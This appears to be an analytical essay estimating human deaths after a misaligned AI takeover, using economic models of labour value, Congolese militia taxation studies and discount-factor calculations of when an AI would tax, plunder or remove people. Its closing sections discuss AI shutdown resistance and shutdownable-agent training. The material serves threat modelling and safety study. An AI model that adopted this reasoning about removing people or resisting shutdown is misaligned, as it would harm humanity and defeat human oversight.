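Greenblatt's estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* depend heavily on the AI caring slightly about humans. He defines death broadly to include an AI rewiring people into very different people, or scanning their brains into computers against their will. He begins with deaths from industrial expansion.

He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a slight reason to prevent these deaths. If they didn't care about people, they might still be rewarded for sparing them, either by aliens they met later or through "acausal" trade, in which parties who can never communicate each do something for the other because they predict that the other will do the same.

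He then estimates about a 20% chance that a slight reason would not be enough. The AIs might be so impatient that even a month's delay seemed a large loss. Several of them might be racing for resources and unable to agree to slow down. Or an AI might never get round to such a minor task, much as people and organisations neglect easy things they care about only slightly. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives 68%, or roughly 70%.

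Greenblatt raises this to about 75%, because the AIs might care much more than slightly, which he thinks is perhaps 30% likely, or might not want to expand quickly. The remaining 25% of cases, in which expansion kills a large share of humanity, include the 15% in which it kills everyone. Counting cases in which it kills a smaller share, he expects expansion to kill about 30% of people on average.

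He then adds deaths from the takeover itself, expecting the struggle to win and keep power to kill about a quarter of people on average if expansion does not cause extinction. He also sees an 8% chance that AIs kill many people because they actively want to. In total, he expects about half of humanity to die. Half of those expected deaths come from the 25% chance of extinction, and the rest come from the other 75% of cases, in which about 35% of people die.

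One reader who replied below the notes accepted the basic argument but put the chance that AIs would have even a slight reason to spare people at no more than 10 to 15%. The reader put the chance of care that came from training at only 1%, and attributed most of the rest to dealings with aliens. If 15% replaces Greenblatt's 85% and the 20% stays the same, the chance that slight care saves most people from expansion falls from about 70% to 12%. This one guess about what AIs will want could therefore account for the difference between expecting half of humanity to die and expecting nearly everyone to die.

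Such guesses can change a lot. A commenter on Soares's post first estimated a 50% chance that AI would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover, and later lowered the estimate to about 20%.

### Bees, wolves and plankton

Brennan-Marquez, whose forum post compared an AI's rule to domestication, argues that creatures with conflicting interests seldom exterminate or subjugate each other. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves roam near their young. The wolves leave the young monkeys alone and find rodents more easily around the geladas, and researchers think the wolves may also keep other predators away. People could wipe out bees but have good reason to protect them, because bees pollinate crops. People and jellyfish mostly avoid each other, and hardly anyone thinks about plankton.

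Brennan-Marquez concludes that greater strength doesn't by itself make an AI more likely to kill people, because strength makes it easier to avoid people or cooperate with them as well as to kill them. This is a fair point about how an AI might deal with a threat, but it leaves out what the AI could gain from the land people live on. That gain grows as the AI becomes better at using land. Brennan-Marquez acknowledges that people have wiped out rainforest species without caring about them either way.

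Counting relationships between species also makes coexistence look safer than it is, because most of the species people ignore live where people have little to build. Humans occupy much of the best land and the sites of the world's mines, ports and power stations. Forest animals on land that farmers wanted for fields would therefore be a better comparison than plankton.

The bees and the wolves survive because they are useful, and pollination is work even if nobody pays for it. Mutual benefit doesn't require guards or taxes, as exploitation does, but either can end when the stronger side finds a substitute that takes fewer resources.

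Brennan-Marquez suggests that an AI might also keep people because they could teach it about taste or emotion, or in case they became useful later. The second reason could appeal even to an AI far stronger than everyone else, since extinction is hard to undo. But the AI could keep that option open by preserving a few thousand people rather than all eight billion.

If an AI was indifferent to people, they would survive as long as it had no use for the places and resources they needed, even if they were not useful, dangerous or liked. Brennan-Marquez gives the example of an AI that wants only to master the game of Go. It could be far stronger than everyone else and still leave people alone if it was content with the computers it had, but if it wanted to play ever better, it would always have a use for another data centre. If there were several powerful AIs, all of them would have to be content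 with what they had. Otherwise, as Greenblatt points out, those that wanted to expand quickly would do so unless the others agreed with them on limits or fought to stop them.

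## What human labour is worth when machines can do it

Thompson expects an AI in power to keep people because they can make things it wants. Yudkowsky expects it to kill them because machines could make more from the same land and energy. Their first disagreement is about whether people would still produce a surplus once machines could do every job. Economists have argued about a similar question for years, usually by asking what would happen to wages.

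### Comparative advantage and upkeep

Suppose that an AI and a person can each make two goods, A and B, and that the AI is far better at both.

| | A per hour | B per hour | A given up for each B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

The AI is 1,000 times as good as the person at making A, but only 20 times as good at making B. In the time it takes to make one B, the AI could make 10 A, while the person could make only a fifth of one A. So the person should make B. The person can make five B in an hour, which saves the AI three minutes of work, and the AI can make 50 A in that time. If the AI gives the person 10 A in exchange for the five B, the person gets ten times as much A as they could have made in that hour, and the AI is still 40 A ahead.

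Economists call this comparative advantage. It holds no matter how good the AI becomes, because the person will always be less far behind at some tasks than at others, unless the AI is ahead by exactly the same factor at everything.

But keeping the person alive takes land and energy. Suppose the same land and energy would run a machine that makes 50 B an hour. An AI that controls them can have 5 B from the person or 50 B from the machine, so it loses 45 B an hour by keeping the person, even though making B is still the person's best job. The principle implies that there is some useful task for everyone, but not that anyone's output will exceed their upkeep, or that they will survive if the AI can take the land they live on.

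If a person does in an hour what an AI does in three minutes, each hour of their work saves three minutes of machine time. Suppose the resources that support the person for that hour could instead run the AI for 30 minutes. The AI would then lose by keeping the person, and would gain only if those resources could run it for less than three minutes. So the AI has to compare the machine time a person saves with the machine time their upkeep could provide, and economists disagree mostly about the upkeep.

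### When computing power is scarce

The economist Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that people could keep good jobs even if AI did everything better. In his example, an AI using a given amount of computing power brings in $1,000 an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor brings in $200. The AI is five times as good a doctor, but every hour it spends with patients gives up $2,000 of engineering work. With the AI as engineer and the human as doctor, the two bring in $2,200 an hour. If the AI sees the patients and the human does something less valuable, they bring in less than $1,200.

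Readers told Smith that he had failed to imagine how cheap computing power would become. He replied that a richer society would keep finding more valuable things to do with it, so using it for lesser jobs would always mean giving up something more valuable.

The example works because the human doctor uses no computing power. A limit that applies only to AI leaves room for people, but both people and AI need energy and land. Smith accepts that if making more computing power took only energy, starving people to run more AI could make economic sense. He doubts it is that simple, because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years (Rock's Law) while energy prices haven't changed much, so something other than energy must be limiting chipmaking. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he added that the real economic danger is AI taking the land and energy that people need, and called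 for some legal limit on data centres.

Thompson, like Smith, argues that a superintelligence would have better uses for its computing power than making zinc. This argument is good as long as chips are the bottleneck. An AI that can't get more chips gains little by clearing farmland, because it has no machines to put there, and it loses almost nothing by leaving the people there. Smith also argues that governments would probably step in before AI priced people out of food. But a misaligned AI in power would have no government above it, so only the chip shortage would protect people.

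### Horses and engines

Horses had a comparative advantage too, in pulling things. The world now has about 40% fewer horses than in 1890, and Europe has about 90% fewer. These figures include riding horses, so the number of working horses has fallen further. Smith points out that food for horses became cheaper over this period. But city land for stables and the time people spent on horses became expensive, and once there were motor vehicles, owners could use both more profitably.

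The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok thinks people would fare better against AI than horses did against engines. He argues that an engine outperforms a horse by about the same factor at every task, whereas an AI might do the work of 1,000 programmers but only two economists. People could then move into the jobs where AI's advantage is small. He notes that even workers with and without degrees are far from perfect substitutes for each other.

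Having only a small gap to the AI does not protect human workers much if the AI also needs fewer resources to run. Suppose an AI does the work of two economists and runs on 10 watts. The 100 watts that a human body needs would run ten such AIs, which could do the work of 20 economists. Supporting a person is a poor use of resources if the AI is far enough ahead at that person's best job, even if its lead varies across jobs.

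Tabarrok also argues that people, unlike horses, can use new technology. Farmers can drive tractors, which is why they still make money although food has become cheap. The same is true of any machine that needs a driver. Early steam railways made even horses' work more valuable, before other engines took it over.

His remaining argument is that people own the machines and will spend the proceeds on things other people make. Chess engines play far better than any human, yet top players still earn a living because audiences would rather watch people. That may well keep many people in work if humans stay in charge. If an AI that cares nothing for people took over, it would own the machines and have no reason to pay extra for work because a human did it.

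Tabarrok also points out that machines have taken over almost everything workers did in 1800, yet workers' share of all income has hardly changed. But in his talk *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek argues that no economic law makes technology create jobs, and that it did so in the past because people were the bottleneck. He expects wages to rise with automation up to some threshold and then suddenly collapse.

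People could also build engines much faster than they could breed horses. Raising and training a new human worker takes about 20 years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Starting another copy of an AI takes minutes, but only if a computer is free to run it, and Smith's argument depends on this limit.

### When a wage doesn't buy food

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, drops the assumption that AI stays scarce. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace a human worker in any job, including physical ones, so adding AGIs to the economy is like adding workers.

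Barnett uses a standard formula for the output of an economy, *Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*, where *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as buildings and machines, *W* is land, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling labour, capital and land together doubles output. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output.

For example, when *a* = ½ and *b* = *c* = ¼, wages fall to a quarter of their original level if AI makes the workforce 16 times as large and nothing else changes, because each worker has less equipment and land to work with. If the AIs also build 16 times as much capital, wages fall only to half their original level. The amount of land is fixed, so technology would have to double everyone's productivity to bring wages back to where they started.

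Barnett thinks AI could speed up invention enough to keep wages stable or raise them for many years. But he doesn't think invention can continue at that pace forever. Growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows, the fixed supply of land and energy pushes wages down again, as it did before the Industrial Revolution.

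In those earlier centuries, hunger put a floor under wages. When wages fell too low, people died, labour became scarcer, and wages recovered. With AGI, the floor is the cost of running another AI, which could be much less than a person needs to live on. Barnett puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100 years.

He doesn't predict mass starvation, because people could live on dividends, welfare or charity. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) even expect full automation to make most people much better off while their wages collapse. Both outcomes depend on people still owning assets, or on someone powerful wanting to support them.

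An AI that owned everything would lose by keeping workers whose wage was below subsistence, even if it took everything they made. The wage is what a worker adds to output, and the price of food reflects what else the land could be used for, so a worker who can't earn enough to eat produces less than their upkeep. Getting rid of some people wouldn't make the rest worth more, as it would have in the past, because AIs would do the missing work.

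### The computing power that replaces a worker

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, is more optimistic about wages. In *We Won’t be Missed* (2025), he assumes that AI can do every kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. An hour of a person's work is then worth as much as the computing power needed to replace it. If one unit of computing power adds $2 to output, and replacing an hour of a surgeon's work takes 40 units, a surgeon can earn at most $80 an hour.

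He also explains why people wouldn't end up with a set of jobs to themselves, even though comparative advantage might suggest they would. Suppose that the economy needs both A and B, and that AIs make all the A while people make all the B. As computing power grows, the AIs make more A, but the supply of B stays the same, so the economy can only keep growing if AIs make B too. Once they do, a B can't be worth more than the 10 A that an AI gives up to make it. An hour of a person's work therefore can't be worth more than 50 A, which an AI makes in three minutes, however rich the economy becomes.

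People might keep some work even when machines can do it. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and live performance, which the economy can grow without. In his account, AIs eventually do all the bottleneck work but might leave some supplementary work to people because it isn't worth the computing power. An AI with no interest in hospitality or live performance would have little reason to preserve people for that work.

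How quickly people lost economic value would depend on what was limiting automation. If computing power is short, AIs take over tasks gradually, starting with those that need the least of it, and wages change smoothly. If the limit is instead an undiscovered method, people with the last skill that machines lack can be extremely valuable until someone finds the method, and then suddenly lose most of that value. An AI ruler might therefore treat a group of specialists very well and have no use for them a month later.

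In the long run, people's share of income goes to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second. Eight billion brains therefore perform around 10²⁶ to 10²⁸, while computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. He concludes that the economy would collapse if half of humanity stopped working today, but that nobody would miss them in a world with AGI.

A ruler still gains from keeping anyone who adds more than they use, even if they add only a trillionth of the total. Restrepo also shows that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI, since they could always set up a zone without AI and work as before. He acknowledges that this argument fails if other resources are scarce, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy. He thinks the harm would be limited, partly because AI would expand the supply of both,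 and partly because people own the land and would collect the rent. If an AI had taken the land, people could not collect rent or set up the zone.

Today's AI chips perform very roughly 10¹² operations a second per watt, so the 10 kilowatts allowed earlier for a person's food and shelter could run chips doing about 10¹⁶ operations a second. That equals his low estimate for a brain and is a hundredth of his high one. If an AI needed as many operations as a brain to do the same work, a person working constantly might save it only about as much power as their upkeep uses, or might save a hundred times as much. However, someone who works eight hours a day for half of their life works only a sixth of the time, which reduces both figures to a sixth. And if chips became a hundred times as efficient, even on the high estimate a person's work would save no more power than their upkeep uses.

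Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much more pessimistic result. As long as some essential task needs a person, people and machines are complements, so more machines make each person more valuable, and a shortage of people holds back the whole economy. Once machines can do every essential task, they become substitutes for people. People then find work only while they are cheaper than machines, and Growiec and Prettner think machines are bound to become cheaper eventually, because computers multiply much faster than people do.

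In their model, an AI that doesn't care about people uses all energy and materials for its own goals, and everyone dies as soon as it takes over. But they assume the takeover happens when machines become able to do all the work, and leave human physical labour out of the equations at that stage. The model therefore has no period in which an AI rules but still needs people. It supports Yudkowsky's prediction for a takeover after full automation, but provides little evidence about an earlier one.

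These economists can all accept comparative advantage and still defend their positions. Smith's case for good jobs depends on a constraint that limits AI but not people. Restrepo assumes that computing power grows, but in his main model people and machines don't compete for anything else. Barnett assumes that AIs multiply until they are limited by the same fixed supply of land and energy that people live on. Growiec and Prettner assume that an AI controls those resources and wants to use them for other purposes. A misaligned AI in power would probably start with too few chips, which is close to what Smith assumes, and move towards Barnett's assumptions as it built more.

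### How many people an AI would keep

People differ widely in what they can do, so a power-seeking AI might find some worth keeping and others not. Horse numbers fell sharply without anyone deciding the fate of the species, because each owner kept only the horses that were profitable or that they enjoyed.

Suppose the resources needed to support one person would let machines make 50 units of whatever the AI wants. A hundred million people with rare skills produce 200 units each, a billion more produce 60, and the other 6.9 billion produce 20. The AI gains 150 units from each person in the most skilled group and 10 from each of the next billion, for a total of 25 billion. It would lose 30 on each of the rest, or 207 billion. So it keeps 1.1 billion people, and nearly seven billion die or are never replaced. If machines then become twice as productive, those resources would yield 100 units,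 and only the hundred million are worth keeping. After another doubling, the AI no longer gains from keeping anyone.

The AI would also have to keep the people its experts relied on. If each of the hundred million experts depended on three people who made nothing for the AI, the four of them would use 200 units, which is all the expert produced. Machines could take over the farming and nursing, and the AI would then use fewer resources to keep its experts and have less need for everyone else.

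An owner who wants fewer horses can slaughter them or stop breeding them. An AI could likewise kill people or limit births, depending on how soon it wanted the land. Even if Thompson is right that an AI would exploit people, most people could still be killed or prevented from having children.

### How much work machines do now

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance projects, such as designing a ring, drawing a floor plan or animating an advertisement. It includes 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which they rate the AI's work at least as good.

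When the index came out in October 2025, the best AI scored 2.5%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. That is a rise from 6 to 99 of 240 projects in 13 months.

AI is also becoming competitive on price. In the July test, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, while the average project had earned a freelancer $600. At a success rate of 15.8%, a client who kept trying would have paid up to about $950 for each usable result. At 41.3% and the same spending limit, the client would pay up to about $360. Longer jobs don't seem safer for people either, since the Center for AI Safety found that AIs were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken humans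 longer.

AI can still complete a project to order more easily than it can replace the person who does it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. There are signs that AI is creating freelance work as well as taking it. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. People and AI still complement each other in much of this work.

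Computing power is scarce for now, as Smith supposes. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once using the best models. Working around the clock, those agents would work as many hours as roughly 140 to 720 million people with 40-hour weeks, which isn't enough to replace everyone. But Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling by a factor of about 13 a year, and billions of agents could already run on the same chips using smaller, more efficient models.

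The Remote Labor Index covers only work that can be delivered as a file, so even a score of 100% would not show whether machines could dig a mine, rewire a house or look after a patient. Anthropic reports substantial progress on robotics tests, but we can't infer from that what share of physical jobs machines could do. An AI that took power today could do without many designers and animators long before it could do without the tens of millions of people who, Cotra guesses, keep its power stations, mines and chip factories running.

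## How time horizon changes the choice

An AI that took power before it had enough robots would gain something by taxing people, at least for a while. Whether it did so would depend on how much it valued later years. In Thompson's model, a ruler taxes people rather than stealing from them if it is patient enough. Olson expected the same of human autocrats, but neither tested this systematically on real rulers. Some of the best evidence comes from the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, where the government has had little control since the 1990s and many armed groups have had to decide how to treat villages that couldn't resist them.

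### Taxing what people can't hide

*On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2018) reconstructs what armed groups did in 650 places in eastern Congo, year by year from 1995. Some were close to being governments. The NDC-R, for example, controlled 108 villages in 2017. It took a census in each village to collect its poll tax, and set its 10% business tax to compete with the Congolese state's rate.

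Two sudden price rises allowed him to see what made such groups settle. In 2000, Sony announced the PlayStation 2, which used the mineral coltan. Speculators drove the price from $90 to $590 a kilogram before it collapsed at the end of the year. Gold rose sharply after 2006 as investors looked for a safe investment. Congo produces too little of either mineral to set the world price, so the armed groups could not have caused these changes.

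Coltan is too bulky for a miner to hide a day's output. When its price rose, armed groups took over the mines, protected them and set up illegal customs posts to tax the ore. A day's output of gold is tiny and easy to hide. When the price of gold rose, the groups settled in the villages where miners' families lived and spent their money. They sold permits to work in the mines, taxed households and food markets, and set up courts and tax offices. A superintelligence could probably see almost everything people produced, so it could tax output directly more easily than a militia could.

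Olson expected people to be better off under a settled bandit than under roving ones. Sánchez de la Sierra finds that households gained when the settled group was a local militia or part of the Congolese army, but not when it came from outside. A misaligned AI would have even less in common with its subjects than a foreign militia does.

The price rises do not show whether rulers hold back because they expect to stay. A higher price makes a mine more worth keeping, but it also attracts rivals who make the mine harder to keep. A better test requires a group that lost control of villages for reasons unrelated to the villages' value.

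### A militia that lost its tax base

*On the Ends of the State* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021) describes such a case in Basile, a remote Congolese chiefdom of about 3,100 square kilometres. By 2009, a Rwandan militia called the FDLR controlled nearly all of it. The militia was notorious for pillage, torture and rape in other areas, but in Basile it collected poll taxes, tolls and market taxes, and ran courts in 94% of the villages. Armed groups of any kind attacked about 6% of these villages a year, compared with 12% of villages elsewhere. Kindness is an unlikely explanation for how the FDLR behaved in Basile, because it descended from the forces that carried out the 1994 Rwandan genocide and had weak ties to the Congolese population.

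In March 2009, 22,000 Congolese and 8,000 United Nations soldiers began an operation called Kimia II to drive out the FDLR militia. The Congolese government agreed to it as a concession to Rwanda over a conflict in another province, so events in Basile don't explain its timing. The militia, which had at most 4,000 fighters there, withdrew into the nearby forest without a fight. The army then guarded the villages poorly. The militia could no longer collect taxes regularly, but it could still raid the villages for half an hour at night and take what it could carry.

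The researchers asked households and local history experts in 239 villages about past taxes and attacks. They compared the change in the 18 villages the FDLR had ruled with the change in other villages over the same period, to remove the effect of anything that made the whole region more or less violent. The share of villages pillaged each year rose by 21 percentage points from a base of 6%. In a group of 18 villages, that means the militia went from pillaging about one a year to about five.

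The published version of the study, *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (2024), covers more years and reports a rise of 22 percentage points from a base of 4%. The militia kept attacking for four or five years, until the army had secured the area. Attempts at conquest did not increase, so the militia was not trying to win the villages back. Attacks meant as punishment rose by only 4 points. Its raiders used informers to find the richer households. The study also draws on interviews with 22 FDLR members, who described 51 attacks, 42 of them motivated by theft. "The bandit is only your friend if he gets something out of it," a member of an armed group had said in an earlier interview.

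Henn and colleagues estimate that before the operation an average village paid about $17,900 a year in taxes, or $1,490 a month, nearly all of it to the militia. An average pillage brought in goods worth about $5,460, or 3.7 months of taxes. So a group that expects to go on taxing a village for longer than that gains more by not pillaging it.

This horizon would be encouragingly short if it carried over to AI, but the estimate is probably too low even for Basile. The $5,460 is what raiders could take in an hour or less, when they had to leave heavy goods behind. In 2008 the militia had all the time it wanted and could have taken far more. The calculation also assumes that a pillaged village pays nothing afterwards. If it could still pay a little, the militia would need to expect a longer stay for taxing to be the better choice. The amounts are also uncertain. The 2021 version put the poll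 tax at about $475 per village a year, whereas the published figures imply nearly $12,000.

After the settled militia left and its fighters turned to raiding, households lost less money but suffered much more violence. Each household had paid about $67 a year, and its yearly losses fell by about $24, counting stolen goods and the informal taxes that soldiers and officials now collected. The share of villages with kidnappings in a given year rose by 23 percentage points from 6%, mostly because raiders forced people to carry the loot, and the share with rapes rose by 12 points from 4%.

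A few years earlier, the government had negotiated the Sun City peace agreement, which offered several rebel groups positions in the army if they gave up their territory. The share of affected villages under rebel control fell from 90% to less than 10% within three years, and violence there did not increase. The army positions replaced the regular income these rebels had lost, which may be why they did not turn to plunder. But many new armed groups then formed, apparently hoping for similar rewards, and some of the former rebels mutinied. The agreement covered different groups in different years, so it shows only that a government can end a militia's taxation without causing widespread pillage.

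The Basile study has a small sample and relies on people's memories of events several years earlier. The militia lost its income when it lost its villages, so hunger could explain the raids just as well as a shorter time horizon. Henn and colleagues reply, fairly convincingly, that a hungry militia would have attacked everywhere, but this one attacked more only in places where it could no longer collect taxes regularly. The study is good evidence that the same armed men will tax or plunder the same people depending on whether they expect to stay. It can't show what they would have done if machines could have farmed Basile without the villagers.

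### An AI that might lose power

Thompson expects backups to make a superintelligence patient. Backups would help it survive, but would not keep it in power. The FDLR, for example, survived Kimia II as an organisation but turned to plunder because it had lost its tax base.

In the model, the danger of losing power has the same effect as impatience. Suppose an AI values next year's zinc as much as this year's, but has a 10% chance each year of losing control for good. It then has a 90% chance of collecting next year's taxes, so its discount factor is 0.9. In the earlier example, the AI could steal 100 and then get 10 a period, or tax and get 40 a period. It taxed if its discount factor was at least two thirds, so this AI would plunder only if its yearly risk of losing power was greater than one in three.

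The AI looks so tolerant of risk only because the example gives it little to steal. There was little to steal in Basile too, where a pillage took a few animals and some household goods. A modern economy has power stations, factories and data centres that took decades to build. If everything within reach is worth 400 (ten years of taxes) instead of 100, the AI needs a discount factor of at least 360/390, or about 0.92, to prefer taxing to plundering. A yearly risk of 8% is then enough to make it plunder. An AI with strong rivals, or one that thinks people might still shut it down, could easily face a risk that high.

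An AI that expects to lose power has reason to plunder only if what it takes is useful to it. The militia could carry goats into the forest, but an AI can't use anything after someone deletes it. If its goal is for paperclips to exist, though, the ones it has already made still count toward that goal after it is deleted, so it has reason to make them quickly. It could also use what it took to build defences and make its hold on power more secure.

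In Basile the danger came from the army, not from the people who paid the taxes. An AI may see its taxpayers as the danger, because they could build a rival. Suppose it gets 1,000 a year from machines and 40 from taxing people, and that its discount factor would be 0.99 if its power were secure. Without people, its income is worth 1,000/(1 − 0.99), or 100,000. If people have a chance *p* each year of overthrowing it, keeping them is worth

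1,040/(1 − 0.99 × (1 − *p*)).

This is more than 100,000 only if *p* is below about 0.04%, or one chance in 2,500 a year. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 would accept a risk of up to one in 225 a year. The more patient AI tolerates less risk because it has more future income to lose. The example leaves out the effort of killing people and the possibility of guarding them, which Shulman thinks would be easy. But it shows that a more patient AI can have more reason to kill people once they pose a threat, even if they pay taxes.

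### Better investments than people

Even a secure, patient AI could have reason to plunder if it could invest what it took at a very high return. Suppose it can either seize 100 now and get nothing more from people, or collect 20 in taxes next year, growing 3% a year after that. If its other investments return *r* a year, the taxes are worth 20/(*r* − 0.03) today. At a return of 5%, they are worth 1,000, ten times what it could seize. At a return of 100%, which doubles its capital every year, they are worth only 20.6.

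Even an AI that cared only about the distant future could do better by seizing everything now. If it seized the 100 and doubled it every year, it would have 102,400 after ten years. If it collected taxes instead and invested them at the same rate, it would have about 21,000. Thompson's long-lived AI might turn down taxes for the same reason that a patient investor sells a slow-growing company to buy a fast-growing one.

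In this example, the AI does better by seizing if its investments earn more than 23% a year. Human investors seldom earn that much for long, but it is far below the growth that Davidson and MacAskill expect once robots and factories can copy themselves. This comparison applies only to things the AI could invest. It could quickly put computers, copper and generators to work, but would have much less use for houses and furniture.

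People's output might also grow with the machines. If capital doubled every year but tax revenue grew by 90% a year, the taxes would be worth 20/(1 − 0.9), or 200, and the AI would do better to keep collecting them. Tax revenue might grow that fast while AI was still directing human workers and each of them was becoming much more productive. Such growth would be harder to achieve once the machines could expand by themselves. People would therefore be in most danger of plunder while the machines were multiplying fastest. Later, if people survived, a steady income from taxes would become more attractive again once shortages of land or energy slowed growth.

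Similarly, the mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that the sole owner of an animal population, such as whales, may make the most money by killing all of them, even with no rivals and no fear of losing them. This happens if the return on other investments is far enough above the fastest rate at which the population can grow, and if even the last animals can be caught at a profit. Overhunting can therefore happen without the cause people often blame, which is that nobody owns the animals and each crew takes as many as it can before other crews do, much as roving bandits strip a village.

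For example, suppose a herd would sell for 100 and grows by 5% a year. An owner who sells only the increase earns 5 a year forever. If he sells the whole herd and invests the money at 10%, he earns 10 a year. Clark's owner therefore exterminates the herd even though he has secure possession of it, which was Olson's remedy for plunder.

A ruler has more reason to keep people alive than a whaler has to spare whales, because a ruler earns money from living taxpayers, as a farmer does from dairy cows, while a whaler earns it only by killing. People's value to the ruler depends on how much they produce, even if they have children slowly. Clark's condition about the last animals might also apply to some people. Whales become harder to find as they become rarer, so hunting them often becomes unprofitable before the last one dies. Similarly, an AI that only wanted people's possessions would have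 little reason to search the mountains for the last poor families. But if it wanted the land or the sunlight, it could kill those families without finding them, by taking what they need to live.

### When the patient AI is the dangerous one

An AI that removed people and gave their land and energy to machines would get an amount *M* in each later period, instead of the *s* that Thompson's AI gets from people it has robbed. Replacing *s* with *M* in his condition gives

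δ(*S* − *M*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *M* is 60, this becomes 40δ ≥ 60, so δ would have to be at least 1.5, but a discount factor can't be above 1. No AI would choose to tax, however patient it was, because removing people would bring it more today and in every later period.

But the AI would need resources to kill people or drive them away and to build machines to replace them, and the attempt might fail. Suppose the resources and the risk together reduce the AI's payoff by 600 at the start. Removing people is then worth 100 − 600 + 60δ/(1 − δ), while taxing them is still worth 40/(1 − δ). As in the original game, the AI can also plunder people, leave them where they are and collect 10 a period from then on.

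| Discount factor δ | Plunder | Tax | Remove people | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110 | 80 | −440 | Plunder |
| 0.8 | 140 | 200 | −260 | Tax |
| 0.95 | 290 | 800 | 640 | Tax |
| 0.98 | 590 | 2,000 | 2,440 | Remove people |

The AI plunders if its discount factor is below two thirds, taxes if it is between two thirds and about 0.964, and removes people if it is higher. At the upper threshold, it is just willing to give up 540 in the first period for an extra 20 in every later one. If a period is a year, that is a return of 3.7% a year, which many human investors accept. If a superintelligence is as patient as Thompson expects, and machines eventually produce more than people from the same resources, his own reasoning implies that the AI would remove people.

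Some risk of losing power would then protect people, as long as they were not the source of that risk. An AI with a 5% yearly risk of being overthrown by a rival has a discount factor of at most 0.95. It would keep taxing people, because it might not last long enough to recover the 600. A completely secure AI might kill the same people. In Olson's theory, a ruler's security instead protects the subjects, because the theory assumes that nothing can replace them.

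As weapons and robots became cheaper, less patient AIs would also find it worthwhile to remove people. If removal cost 200 instead of 600, the upper threshold would fall from 0.964 to 0.875. A patient AI might still wait if the cost was falling by more than about 20 per period, which is the output it would lose with each period of delay. An AI that already planned to remove people could therefore go on taxing them for years after machines had overtaken them.

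### Would a short-sighted AI be safer?

Thompson's warning that short-sighted AIs could become plunderers is about an AI that already rules, but developers would make an AI short-sighted to keep it from trying to take over. A takeover requires effort long before it brings any benefit, and an AI that cares only about the next hour has no reason to spend months winning people's trust so that it can betray them later.

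A patient AI also has more reason to stop people from switching it off. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Elliott Thornley proves that, under certain conditions, the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. Suppose an AI can avoid shutdown by giving up 30 units of value now, and will then gain 10 in each later period. If its discount factor is δ, those gains are worth 10δ/(1 − δ) to it now, which is more than 30 only if δ is above 0.75.

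*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses a related result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about AIs in situations they never met in training. An AI that shuts down stays in one state forever, while one that keeps running may be able to return to many other states again and again. If a set of goals makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those other states makes a patient enough AI stay on. If there are many such states and all these sets of goals are equally likely, the AI will probably resist shutdown.

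Thorstad rejects the assumption that they are equally likely. He argues that an AI that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one. Similarly, an AI that has learned to respect requests to stop may also respect them in a new situation. This is a good objection to the claim that most AIs will resist shutdown, but it doesn't affect the simpler point that, among AIs that want to keep running, a patient one will give up more to do so than an impatient one.

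Thompson cites Thornley's later work as an example of giving AIs short-term preferences, but Thornley's proposal is slightly different. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley suggests training AIs to have preferences only between lives of the same length. Such an AI would rather collect five coins than three in a life of ten steps, but it would have no preference between a life of ten steps and a life of a hundred. It could still plan carefully for the hundredth step, but it would have no reason to give anything up for a better chance of reaching it.

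*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to train such AIs. The reward is designed to make them vary how long they run while doing as well as possible within each length. Thorstad describes later experiments in which agents collected coins on a small grid and could press a button to make the game longer. In one of his examples, an agent that normally has two moves can get three more by pressing the button. An ordinary agent learns to press it if this leads to more coins. An agent trained by the new method sometimes presses it and sometimes takes the nearest coin, however many coins the longer game offers. A 2026 follow-up, *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, found that, in situations new to them, trained agents were also significantly less likely to give something up to influence when they were shut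 down.

Thorstad objects that this makes AIs less useful, because many worthwhile projects need an agent that will try to stay around to finish them. A company might therefore choose not to train its AIs this way, or stop doing so when a competitor's AI did better.

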